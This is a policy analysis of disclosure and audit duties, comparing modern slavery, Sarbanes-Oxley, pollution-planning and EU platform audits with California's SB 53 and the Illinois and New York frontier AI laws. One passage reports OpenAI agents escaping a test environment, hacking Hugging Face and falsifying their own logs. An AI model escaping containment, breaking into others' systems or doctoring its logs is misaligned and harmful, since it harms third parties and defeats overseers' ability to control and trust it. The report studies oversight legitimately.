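Requiring companies to cover set topics in their statements under Australia's Modern Slavery Act helped less than supporters had hoped. The Human Rights Law Centre, an advocacy group, told an official review in November 2022 that the Act had led to more awareness, policies and staff training, but that compliance with the criteria was still patchy and companies were not competing to do better. The Centre and its partners had checked statements from about 100 companies in industries with known risks, and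 found that 77% failed to meet the basic reporting requirements in the first year and 66% in the second. John McMillan, who led the review, concluded in 2023 that there was no hard evidence that the Act had yet made a meaningful difference to people living in modern slavery.

The two countries also differ in their revenue thresholds and in whether companies must use the register, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the criteria. Still, the Australian criteria had a clear advantage in that researchers knew what to look for and could calculate a failure rate, whereas a British company that left out an optional topic had broken no rule. The criteria did much less to improve quality, because a company can "describe the risks" in its supply chain with a general sentence about the industry.

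### Audits of internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to report every year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. One such control is a rule that the person who approves a payment cannot also record it. The company's external auditor must then examine and report on the same controls. The section is less than a page long, but the Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supply the detail.

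The Board adopted its first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, in March 2004, and larger companies began to comply at the end of that year. Regulators had given managers very little guidance on their own assessment, so many companies followed the long manual written for auditors.

The costs surprised almost everyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission had predicted that the managers' assessment would cost each company about $91,000 a year. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, 217 companies reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey included auditors' fees and covered large companies, with average revenue of about $5 billion. The gap was still big enough to make the rule a political problem.

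The spending did uncover problems. Roughly one in six companies reported a material weakness in the first year, meaning a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts. But auditors, who worried about inspections and lawsuits, were also testing large numbers of minor controls that were unlikely to matter.

In 2007 the Board replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5. Auditors now had to start where a serious error was most likely and work down from there. They still had to evaluate the controls, but no longer the managers' own process for assessing them, and they could rely more on work by the company's internal auditors. The Commission issued separate guidance for managers at about the same time. In a survey the Commission published in 2009, the average annual cost for companies subject to the audit fell 19% after these changes, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some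 of the saving probably came from practice, since companies no longer had to document all their controls from scratch.

Lower costs do not show that the audits caught the right problems. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only about a third had disclosed the weakness at the time, even though the Board had a standard, inspectors and the power to punish auditors.

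### Pollution-prevention plans

In the late 1980s, campaigners in Massachusetts seemed likely to win a ban on a wide range of toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated a compromise, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, which required factories to plan how they could use less of these chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plan.

The Massachusetts law specifies what a factory's plan must contain but does not prescribe an outcome. The plan must cover each production unit that uses a listed chemical. It must evaluate the available alternatives on technical and economic grounds, project future chemical use, and give the expected cost and savings of each change the factory intends to make. A state-certified planner must confirm that the plan meets these criteria.

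By the mid-1990s, 14 states had planning laws for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes in releases at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some with a duty to plan and some without. Comparing changes guards against the possibility that factories in the planning states were cleaner to begin with. Factories under a planning law cut their releases by more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash report Bennear's estimate of the extra cut in releases as nearly 60,000 pounds. The advantage lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law.

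Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* also found more pollution prevention in states with reporting and mandatory planning, using data from 1991 to 2001 on facilities of S&P 500 companies. Both studies relied on releases that the factories reported themselves. This matters because closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures, as *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out.

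A survey from Massachusetts helps explain why the benefit faded. *TUR Planning and TUR Planners* (2021), by the state's TURA program, describes a questionnaire sent to all 561 reporting facilities in 2008 and 2009, which just over a third answered. In their first round of planning, 70% of respondents said they always or usually found new ways to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. The figure fell to 36% in the second round, and in later rounds only 4% said they usually did. Planners had found the cheap and obvious changes early, and the law gave them no reason to make expensive ones.

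Some factories still took the work seriously. In 2019 interviews, planners said the process could take several months and involve staff from across the factory, or only a few days if the factory had changed little and treated the plan as a formality. When the state examined a small sample of plans in full, it found missing documents, incomplete cost estimates and plans with no schedule for carrying them out. It also found opportunities that the factories had missed. Campbell and Levenstein also interviewed planners and concluded in *Low Hanging Fruit* that the planning had led to only limited change.

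The reports were also useful regardless of the quality of any one plan. When officials considered stricter treatment of formaldehyde, they already knew which companies in the state used it, according to Nash. Few other states collected such data.

### Which features led to learning

| Reporting duty | Content in the original law | Who supplied the rest | What improved | What stayed weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
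| US environmental impact statements | Five broad subjects | Courts, then the Council | Agencies hired specialists and had to consider the findings | Very long documents with vague forecasts |
| UK modern slavery statements | Six optional topics | Companies and their advisers | More companies published something | Poor statements and missing ones |
| Australian modern slavery statements | Seven mandatory criteria | Official guidance | Omissions became visible and somewhat rarer | No penalties and little evidence of better conditions |
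| Sarbanes-Oxley audits | A short duty to assess and audit controls | The Board, in 2004 and again in 2007 | Costs fell and auditors concentrated on larger risks | Many weaknesses went unreported |
| State pollution-prevention plans | Detailed contents in Massachusetts, no required outcome | Certified planners and state guidance | Releases fell for about six years | Later plans found little that was new |

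Reports improved most where someone could reject a bad one. Judges rejected bad impact statements, and the Board could discipline auditors. In Britain nobody used such a power, and a company that published two empty paragraphs was no worse off than one that investigated its suppliers.

When reviewers punished only omissions, federal agencies wrote hundreds of extra pages and auditors tested minor controls, because doing too much was safer for them than doing too little. Reviewers therefore need to be able to object to unnecessary work as well as to omissions.

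Revising the requirements also mattered. The Board replaced an expensive standard after three years, while the Council took nearly nine to issue its first binding rules and never managed to enforce its page limit. Massachusetts factories had to update their plans every two years, but the basic question stayed the same and they ran out of new answers.

Some of this evidence applies to AI better than the rest. Bennear could count pounds of chemicals at thousands of factories. Nobody will be able to run a comparable study of frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them and perhaps no disasters to count. The National Academies had the same problem when they examined rules for other high-hazard industries. They suggested that regulators track near misses and similar warning signs, but cautioned that these may not correlate closely enough with major accidents to serve as an enforceable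 target.

The incentives may also be worse in AI. A factory that uses less solvent often saves money, and a 1997 evaluation in Massachusetts estimated that the law saved companies $88.2 million and cost them $49.4 million. By contrast, delaying a model's release to run more tests usually costs the developer money, so the pollution studies may overstate what a planning duty alone would achieve in AI.

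### Options for an early reporting duty

A legislature that does not want to wait for mature standards could start by requiring a short list of checkable facts. For each model, the list might include the tests the developer ran, the version it tested, the dates and results, and the name of the executive who approved the release. Australia's experience suggests requiring specific facts, because a duty to "describe" or "approach" a subject is too easy to satisfy. Developers could explain their broader reasoning in any form until there was enough experience to standardise it.

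The law should also name a body that must issue guidance by a fixed date, as the FRONTIER Act would and the Illinois law does not. Guidance written quickly is more likely to have flaws, and even the accounting Board, which took 20 months to write its first standard, had to replace it. A quick first version is reasonable if the law also schedules its revision, perhaps after the first round of reports and then every two years. The guidance should address developers as well as auditors, or developers may write their frameworks to suit the auditors' checklist. It could include examples of passages that the regulator considers inadequate, to make boilerplate harder to defend.

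Scheduled revision should change the questions as well as the format. After two or three rounds, a developer will have fixed the problems that were easy to find, and asking for the same plan again will mostly produce the same text. The regulator could instead choose one subject for closer study each year, such as the security of model weights or the internal use of models, and reduce routine reporting on the others.

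Audits can also be phased in. In the first year, an auditor might check only basic facts, such as whether a test took place on the date and with the model version that the developer reported. Audits of newer or more subjective content could begin a year or two later, once auditors had seen several developers' reports and the regulator had issued guidance. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's examination for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The statute should therefore set the later start date, so that a delay meant for learning does not become an exemption.

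The largest developers will have published frameworks under California's law for two years before the first Illinois audits. This gives Illinois a partial, unplanned phase-in, and the state could use those documents to work out what an auditor can realistically check.

Candour is harder to design for. A legislature could let developers report their own weaknesses to the regulator in confidence, and give them some protection from penalties if they fix the problems promptly. Coglianese and Crum point to an anonymous system US aviation regulators run for reports of dangerous behaviour by pilots. Confidential reports would help the regulator write better guidance, but the public would see less, and a careless developer might use the protection to escape blame. Limiting the protection to problems the developer reports before anyone else finds them would reduce that risk.

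## What AI developers have reported under open-ended laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, provides the first evidence of what AI developers write when a law lists the subjects of a report but sets no standard for its quality.

### Why California asked for evidence first

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required leading AI companies to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and then convened a group of experts. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. Committee staff called the new bill "very light-touch" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

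*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting for better evidence leaves serious risks unmanaged. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence first. The companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies check their claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

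This plan depends on someone checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to do this, so enforcement would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues also think California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

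If the approach works, it should do more than increase the number of published documents. Officials should learn about important dangers from required reports before they read about them in the news. Someone should also have checked developers' claims against their records, and legislators should be able to name a rule they changed because of the reports.

### What "approach" and "handle" let a company leave out

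California and Illinois each ask a large developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects. New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the subjects on its list.

Under the California wording, a company required to write about its use of outside testers could say that it values outside expertise and seeks it where appropriate. That sentence describes an approach but omits who the testers are, which models they examine and what happens if they find a problem. In New York, the attorney general could object that the sentence lacks detail and describes an attitude instead of a practice.

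However, a developer could still comply with New York's wording even if its testing was poor. For example, it could disclose that it gives testers two days with each model and may ignore their findings, which would be useful for readers to know. None of the three states sets the thresholds or the minimum safeguards.

The penalties also give companies a reason to be vague, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one. SB 53 holds large developers to their published commitments, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's demand for detail might counteract this incentive, but its law does not take effect until January 2027, so there are no filings to compare yet.

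### Legal documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 19 December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary.

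OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond legal requirements.

At least two leading developers keep a legal document separate from their voluntary policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public frameworks of twelve developers and found separate legal documents only from these two. xAI instead renamed its existing framework to match California's term, two days before SB 53 took effect.

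A company may have good reasons to keep two documents. For example, it may want to experiment with new safety practices without risking a fine each time it changes them. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be harder for the state to enforce.

The voluntary policy also isn't always the more demanding document. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a passage from its policy describing its planned security audits, including sample checks of its controls and tests by expert attackers. The closest text Zhu could find was in the compliance framework, which states that Anthropic's security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". The framework has legal force, but its statement drops most of the detail an auditor would need.

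Anthropic lists the changes to its compliance framework and promises to justify them, which is more than SB 53 requires. But when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the first three versions from its website, so readers could not check the list against them.

### Three frameworks side by side

The table compares the policies three developers use to make decisions about their models. Most of the wording comes from passages that Zhu quotes.

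| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Regular risk reports replace an earlier trigger based on a fourfold rise in effective computing power | "High" and "Critical" levels for each type of risk | Named levels, such as AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
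| Required mitigations | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if Anthropic has a clear lead | Safeguards for High models, which OpenAI may adjust if a competitor releases a similar model without them | A written safety case; the added risk compared with competitors' models may inform the decision to release |
| Who decides | An earlier version let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An "appropriate governance function", which replaced three named councils |
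| Internal use | The promise to delay covers development as well as release | Critical models need safeguards during development | Safety reviews extend to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research |

All three developers let competition affect what they must do. To determine whether OpenAI could relax a safeguard, an auditor would have to judge whether a competitor had released a similar model without one. To check Anthropic's promise to delay, an auditor would need to know whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. The auditor may not be able to answer either question from the developer's own records.

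The thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. Google DeepMind's previous version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration. Without that example, two careful auditors could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

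Outsiders know least about how developers use their own models internally, even though SB 53 added a new reporting requirement for this use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule", according to the text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

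These summaries are confidential, so the public cannot judge whether they are informative. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a list of key facts for developers to disclose, with redactions or secure audits to protect sensitive details. It acknowledges that developers could treat the list, which is meant as a minimum, as the most they need to disclose.

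### Did the law make developers more candid?

The leading developers published safety frameworks before SB 53, so the existence of a framework is little evidence of the law's effect. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly concluded that modest state AI bills that matched industry practice passed, while the most demanding ones did not. SB 53's main effect on these frameworks may be to make it legally risky for companies to abandon or misdescribe them.

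Zhu tested whether developers are candid about how their commitments have changed. Zhu traced each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and recorded any change that affected its meaning, such as a higher threshold or a switch from "will" to "may", then checked whether the developer's changelog or announcement disclosed the change.

Developers published accounts of eight of the revisions Zhu traced. Those eight contained 392 such changes. The developers did not mention 30% of them and referred to another 34% only in general terms, for instance by saying that they had "sharpened" their definitions. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

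Most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Across all twelve revisions, developers changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them. They were less likely to describe a weakening fully than a strengthening, mainly because they described weakenings vaguely more often. They left out similar shares of each entirely (33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings).

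SB 53 does not seem to have solved this problem. Developers failed to fully explain 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in five completed afterwards. The sample is too small, and the companies too different, to show that the law made things worse. AI models did much of the classification, and no second person independently checked it. The models often disagreed about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

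The law lets much of this continue. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not have to list every commitment that changed.

Some revisions strengthen a developer's commitments and others weaken them. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with its regulatory obligations. This is the clearest example of a legal minimum weakening a voluntary commitment. In June, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a particular test and replaced it with general language about acceptable risk.

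Other developers added detail. Meta's April 2026 revision contained 57 new commitments. It also weakened Meta's response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", a change Meta stated openly. Google DeepMind's revision that month strengthened 10 of the 16 existing commitments it changed.

Independent scores don't yet show whether the frameworks have improved. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025, providing a baseline from before SB 53 took effect. More recently, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine AI companies twice a year, had warned that many were quietly retreating from their safety commitments. Scoring the 2026 frameworks against the same 65 criteria would allow a fairer comparison, but it would not separate the law's effect from the effects of changes in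 technology and competition.

### What developers send to the EU

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send each update of their safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The AI Office could therefore run Zhu's comparison for every signatory, including versions the public cannot see.

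OpenAI wrote its public *Frontier Governance Framework* for both the EU Code and SB 53. The framework's risk tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, but the Code requires signatories to assess it. Anthropic added early risk tiers for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026. European rules have probably broadened what both companies publish, although either might have added manipulation anyway.

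The more detailed reports on individual models go to the AI Office. Outsiders have no general right to read them, so they can't tell whether developers are more candid with the European regulator than with the public. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, too recently to judge how it will use them.

### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that it was confident it had complied.

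The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before releasing the model. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing state law. The dispute shows how vague wording can protect a developer even when outsiders know what it did.

A much more serious incident followed in the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. California learned the details because OpenAI published them and allowed outside researchers to investigate. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

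That interpretation is disputable. Under certain conditions, SB 53 requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The researchers found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which may count as such deception. But the law excludes some behaviour during evaluations, and this incident began in a cybersecurity test. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that it was "far from clear" whether any of the three state laws would have required a report.

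Either way, the law failed to produce evidence in the kind of case it was designed for. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible Assembly committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If legislators improve SB 53 because of the incident, they will be acting on evidence that OpenAI chose to disclose.

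Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Some of these cases may have appeared in OpenAI's confidential summaries to the state, but the public could not check.

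California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the state accuses the company of misleading the public and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing for public nuisance and for violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53, although the state can use the Unfair Competition Law to pursue breaches of other statutes. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the case, and California has not announced a penalty under SB 53 against any developer.

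## The criteria an auditor measures against

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, the dispute was more about what the framework required than about what OpenAI had done. An auditor would have faced the same difficulty, because no one can judge a company's conduct until someone decides what to compare it with.

### Three questions an audit can answer

| Question | Who sets the criteria | Example of a finding |
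|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its own framework? | The company | It ran every test it had promised before releasing the model |
| Does the framework meet an outside standard? | A legislature, regulator or standards body | The framework leaves out a test that the standard requires |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Whoever decides how much danger society should tolerate | The safeguards leave too high a chance of mass casualties |

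A developer can do well on one question and badly on another, as with the two reviews in the FRONTIER Act. It might meet a respected outside standard and still release a dangerous model, because the standard's writers did not foresee the danger.

An auditor can usually check whether a company followed its own framework by comparing the framework with test records and interviewing staff. The auditor can check the framework against an outside standard only if one exists. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the auditor would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and decide how high a chance to tolerate.

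The Illinois audit mainly assesses whether a developer followed its own framework, but many readers will want to know whether the developer's models are safe. They may assume that a favourable audit means the models are safe unless the auditor states prominently that it does not.

### What makes criteria usable

The accounting profession's international standard for audits of things other than financial accounts, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), requires criteria to have five characteristics. The table applies them to the phrase "we may also solicit external expert input", from a developer's framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives this phrase as an example of a promise nobody can audit. The definitions follow summaries by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, and Ciferi, a website for auditors.

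| Characteristic | Meaning | How the phrase does |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Helps readers make decisions | Poorly: the company complies whether or not it asks anyone |
| Complete | Leaves out nothing that could change the conclusion | Poorly: it omits which experts, which models and what happens to their advice |
| Reliable | Lets different auditors reach reasonably consistent results | Poorly: one auditor might count a phone call to a professor as expert input, and another might not |
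| Neutral | Does not bias the conclusion | Poorly: the only possible finding is compliance |
| Understandable | Readers will not interpret it in very different ways | Poorly: some readers will take it as a promise of outside review |

If the company had written that two outside biosecurity specialists would review its test results before each release, an auditor could check whether it had kept that commitment. The commitment might still be incomplete, since the company could ignore what the specialists said.

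According to Ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, auditors may presume that established criteria are suitable, but they must assess criteria that a company has developed for itself. They should not accept the work if the criteria are unsuitable. Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor every year, but if the developer's framework consists mostly of phrases like the one above, a firm that follows ISAE 3000 strictly might have to decline. The developer could then hire a less scrupulous firm.

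Whether criteria are suitable also depends on who will read the report. ICAEW warns that criteria designed for reports to a regulator may not suit a broader audience. An attorney general may need to know whether a developer broke the law, while a hospital buying access to a model may care more about how well the model's safeguards work.

### What the Illinois auditor must check

Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act requires an annual audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include more than a developer's duty to follow its own framework, but they are only part of the Act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights therefore describes the audit too narrowly, as a check on whether a developer follows its own framework, and the law firm Cooley describes it too broadly, as an audit of compliance with the Act.

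Besides the framework and the transparency reports, the auditor has to cover the developer's yearly review of its framework, its justification for any material change, the summaries it sends to the state about risk from internal use, and its explanation of redactions.

The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so it falls outside the audit. An auditor would have to mention a developer's failure to report an incident to the state only if the developer had also broken a Section 10 duty, for instance by ignoring its own procedure for responding to incidents. Legislators may not have intended this gap, because elsewhere the Act allows developers to comply through an equivalent federal regime only if that regime's auditors examine incident reporting as well as risk assessment.

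Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor a limited way to look beyond the framework. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block almost every request for help with a weapon, while its own tests show that one request in five gets through. Its framework may permit the release, but the announcement is still misleading. The ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. It also gives the auditor little to check if the developer says almost nothing in public.

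The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and list any "material deviations", with the reasons for them. The Act defines neither term. A developer might promise 200 tests and run all of them except the only test for help with biological weapons. A sensible auditor would call this a material deviation, but nothing in the Act stops an auditor from finding substantial compliance because the developer ran 99.5% of the tests. Requiring auditors to judge materiality by the possible consequences, and to reach a separate conclusion on each duty, would leave less room for that finding.

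The report must also contain a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out its safety commitments and given them enough power to do so. This could be the most informative part of the audit. An auditor could ask what happened the last time a safety executive objected to a release. The answer would help show whether the developer makes decisions separately from its paperwork, which would make the audit ceremonial. However, the Act does not define internal controls or describe good ones. After Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting board wrote detailed standards for assessing internal controls, but Illinois has not assigned anyone to write them for AI audits.

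Finally, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, which cover matters such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence. These rules could help an auditor examine a developer's test records properly, but not decide whether the developer's threshold for withholding a model was too high. That decision requires criteria, and most of the detailed criteria in Illinois will come from the developer's own framework.

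The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The agency could issue this guidance without waiting for new legislation, and could use it to define the Act's vaguest terms.

### A strict developer can look worse than a lax one

Suppose two companies each release three models in a year and run the same test on every model, in which specialists make 1,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Each company's framework sets the highest success rate at which it may release a model.

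| | Threshold in framework | First model | Second model | Third model | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20% | 12% | 15% | 18% | Complied every time |
| Developer B | 1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% | One deviation |

Developer B's worst model gave dangerous help about one-ninth as often as Developer A's best. Yet Developer A gets a clean report, while the auditor must report Developer B, which also faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

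Developer B did break a promise, and readers should know about it. But its managers may learn to set looser thresholds. Suppose they expect one release in three to miss the 1% threshold, and think each miss would cost the company $6 million in penalties, legal fees and lost business. The strict threshold then has an expected cost of $2 million per release. If they raise the threshold to 20%, the expected cost falls almost to zero, even though the models are just as dangerous.

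They could also make the change shortly before a release. Illinois, like California, gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework. Developer B could raise its threshold to 2% the week before releasing its third model, and the auditor would have no deviation from the threshold to report.

Other pressures work against this, because a published threshold of 20% would look terrible and customers or journalists might compare it with a competitor's. But developers can avoid the comparison by describing their thresholds in words instead of numbers, as most of them now do. Zhu found that developers had weakened, removed or relocated most of the commitments they changed, which is consistent with this incentive but doesn't show what caused the changes.

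Now suppose a regulator sets a maximum of 5% for every developer. Developer A exceeds it three times. Developer B never exceeds it but misses its own stricter limit once. If the auditor reports results against the regulator's limit separately from results against each company's own, readers can see which company is more careful. A law could also punish breaches of the regulator's limit more severely than breaches of stricter voluntary promises, so that companies have less reason to abandon those promises.

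A minimum standard would not remove the incentive entirely. Developer B could still save money by loosening its threshold from 1% to just under 5%, and other companies might settle there too. The regulator would also have to specify the test. Otherwise a developer could meet the 5% limit by hiring inexperienced testers who rarely extract anything dangerous.

### Audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

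The closest existing precedent for the Illinois audit is the one required by the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online platforms on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Auditors published their first reports in late 2024. As in Illinois, they had to apply a new law that left many of its terms undefined.

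Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a platform must give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor should base the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks needs changing, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments" rather than fail the platform.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, by Holznagel (2025), examined how auditors used this freedom. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY copied the text of each legal duty and added "management's definition" of its terms where one existed. For example, the law requires Facebook to handle some complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook had defined as within 72 hours. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no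 instance of EY calling one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's option did not stay switched on. EY did not treat this as a problem. Holznagel suggests this was because EY had never worked out what a genuine choice would require.

Holznagel argues that the law itself is the criterion, so auditors have to interpret it even if they sometimes disagree with one another. On this view, the rule about benchmarks concerns only measurement, and a platform cannot use it to decide what its legal duties mean. An auditor who never questions the company's definitions can't tell readers whether the company obeyed the law, though the Commission's wording makes EY's approach understandable. The reports did at least publish those definitions.

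Results in the first round varied widely. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, counted the conclusions for all 19 services, five of which appear below.

| Service | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| AliExpress | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
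| Booking.com | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |

These figures reflect differences between auditors as well as between companies. Most auditors followed ISAE 3000, but those of Wikipedia and X did not. Zornetta points out that Wikipedia's auditor found it compliant with a rule on report templates that had not yet come into force. A year later, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Wikipedia's conduct is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

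KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the Act, found that 79% of conclusions on individual duties were positive in the second round, up from 72%, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. These percentages appear to exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and the second round included some new platforms. But auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, and declined to give one for Facebook and Instagram. A reader who saw only the overall opinion would learn little about which services had serious problems.

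Auditors did best when they could check a number. At the online retailer Zalando, Deloitte applied the company's own methods to its internal data, got different figures from those Zalando had published, and concluded that the published information was wrong. Auditing a company against its own methods can expose such errors, and an AI auditor could recalculate a developer's published test results in the same way.

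Auditors were much more reluctant to judge harder subjects. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms. On the duty to assess risks to society, EY checked that YouTube had a scoring method and had followed it, but did not clearly say whether YouTube had reached the right answer. KPMG found that auditors made an unusually high number of comments on this duty. It attributed this to broad and subjective interpretation of the duty and called for further guidance.

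Auditors also skipped many duties that the Commission was investigating, saying it might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel could find no basis for this in the Act, and noted that an audit should matter most where a regulator already suspects a breach. FTI Consulting, X's auditor, showed that auditors could still assess such duties when it examined X's risk assessments despite an open investigation. It reported that it had seen no evidence that the assessments were robust. But Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* reported that FTI also found that X gave researchers proper access to its data, while the Commission alleged the opposite in its preliminary charges.

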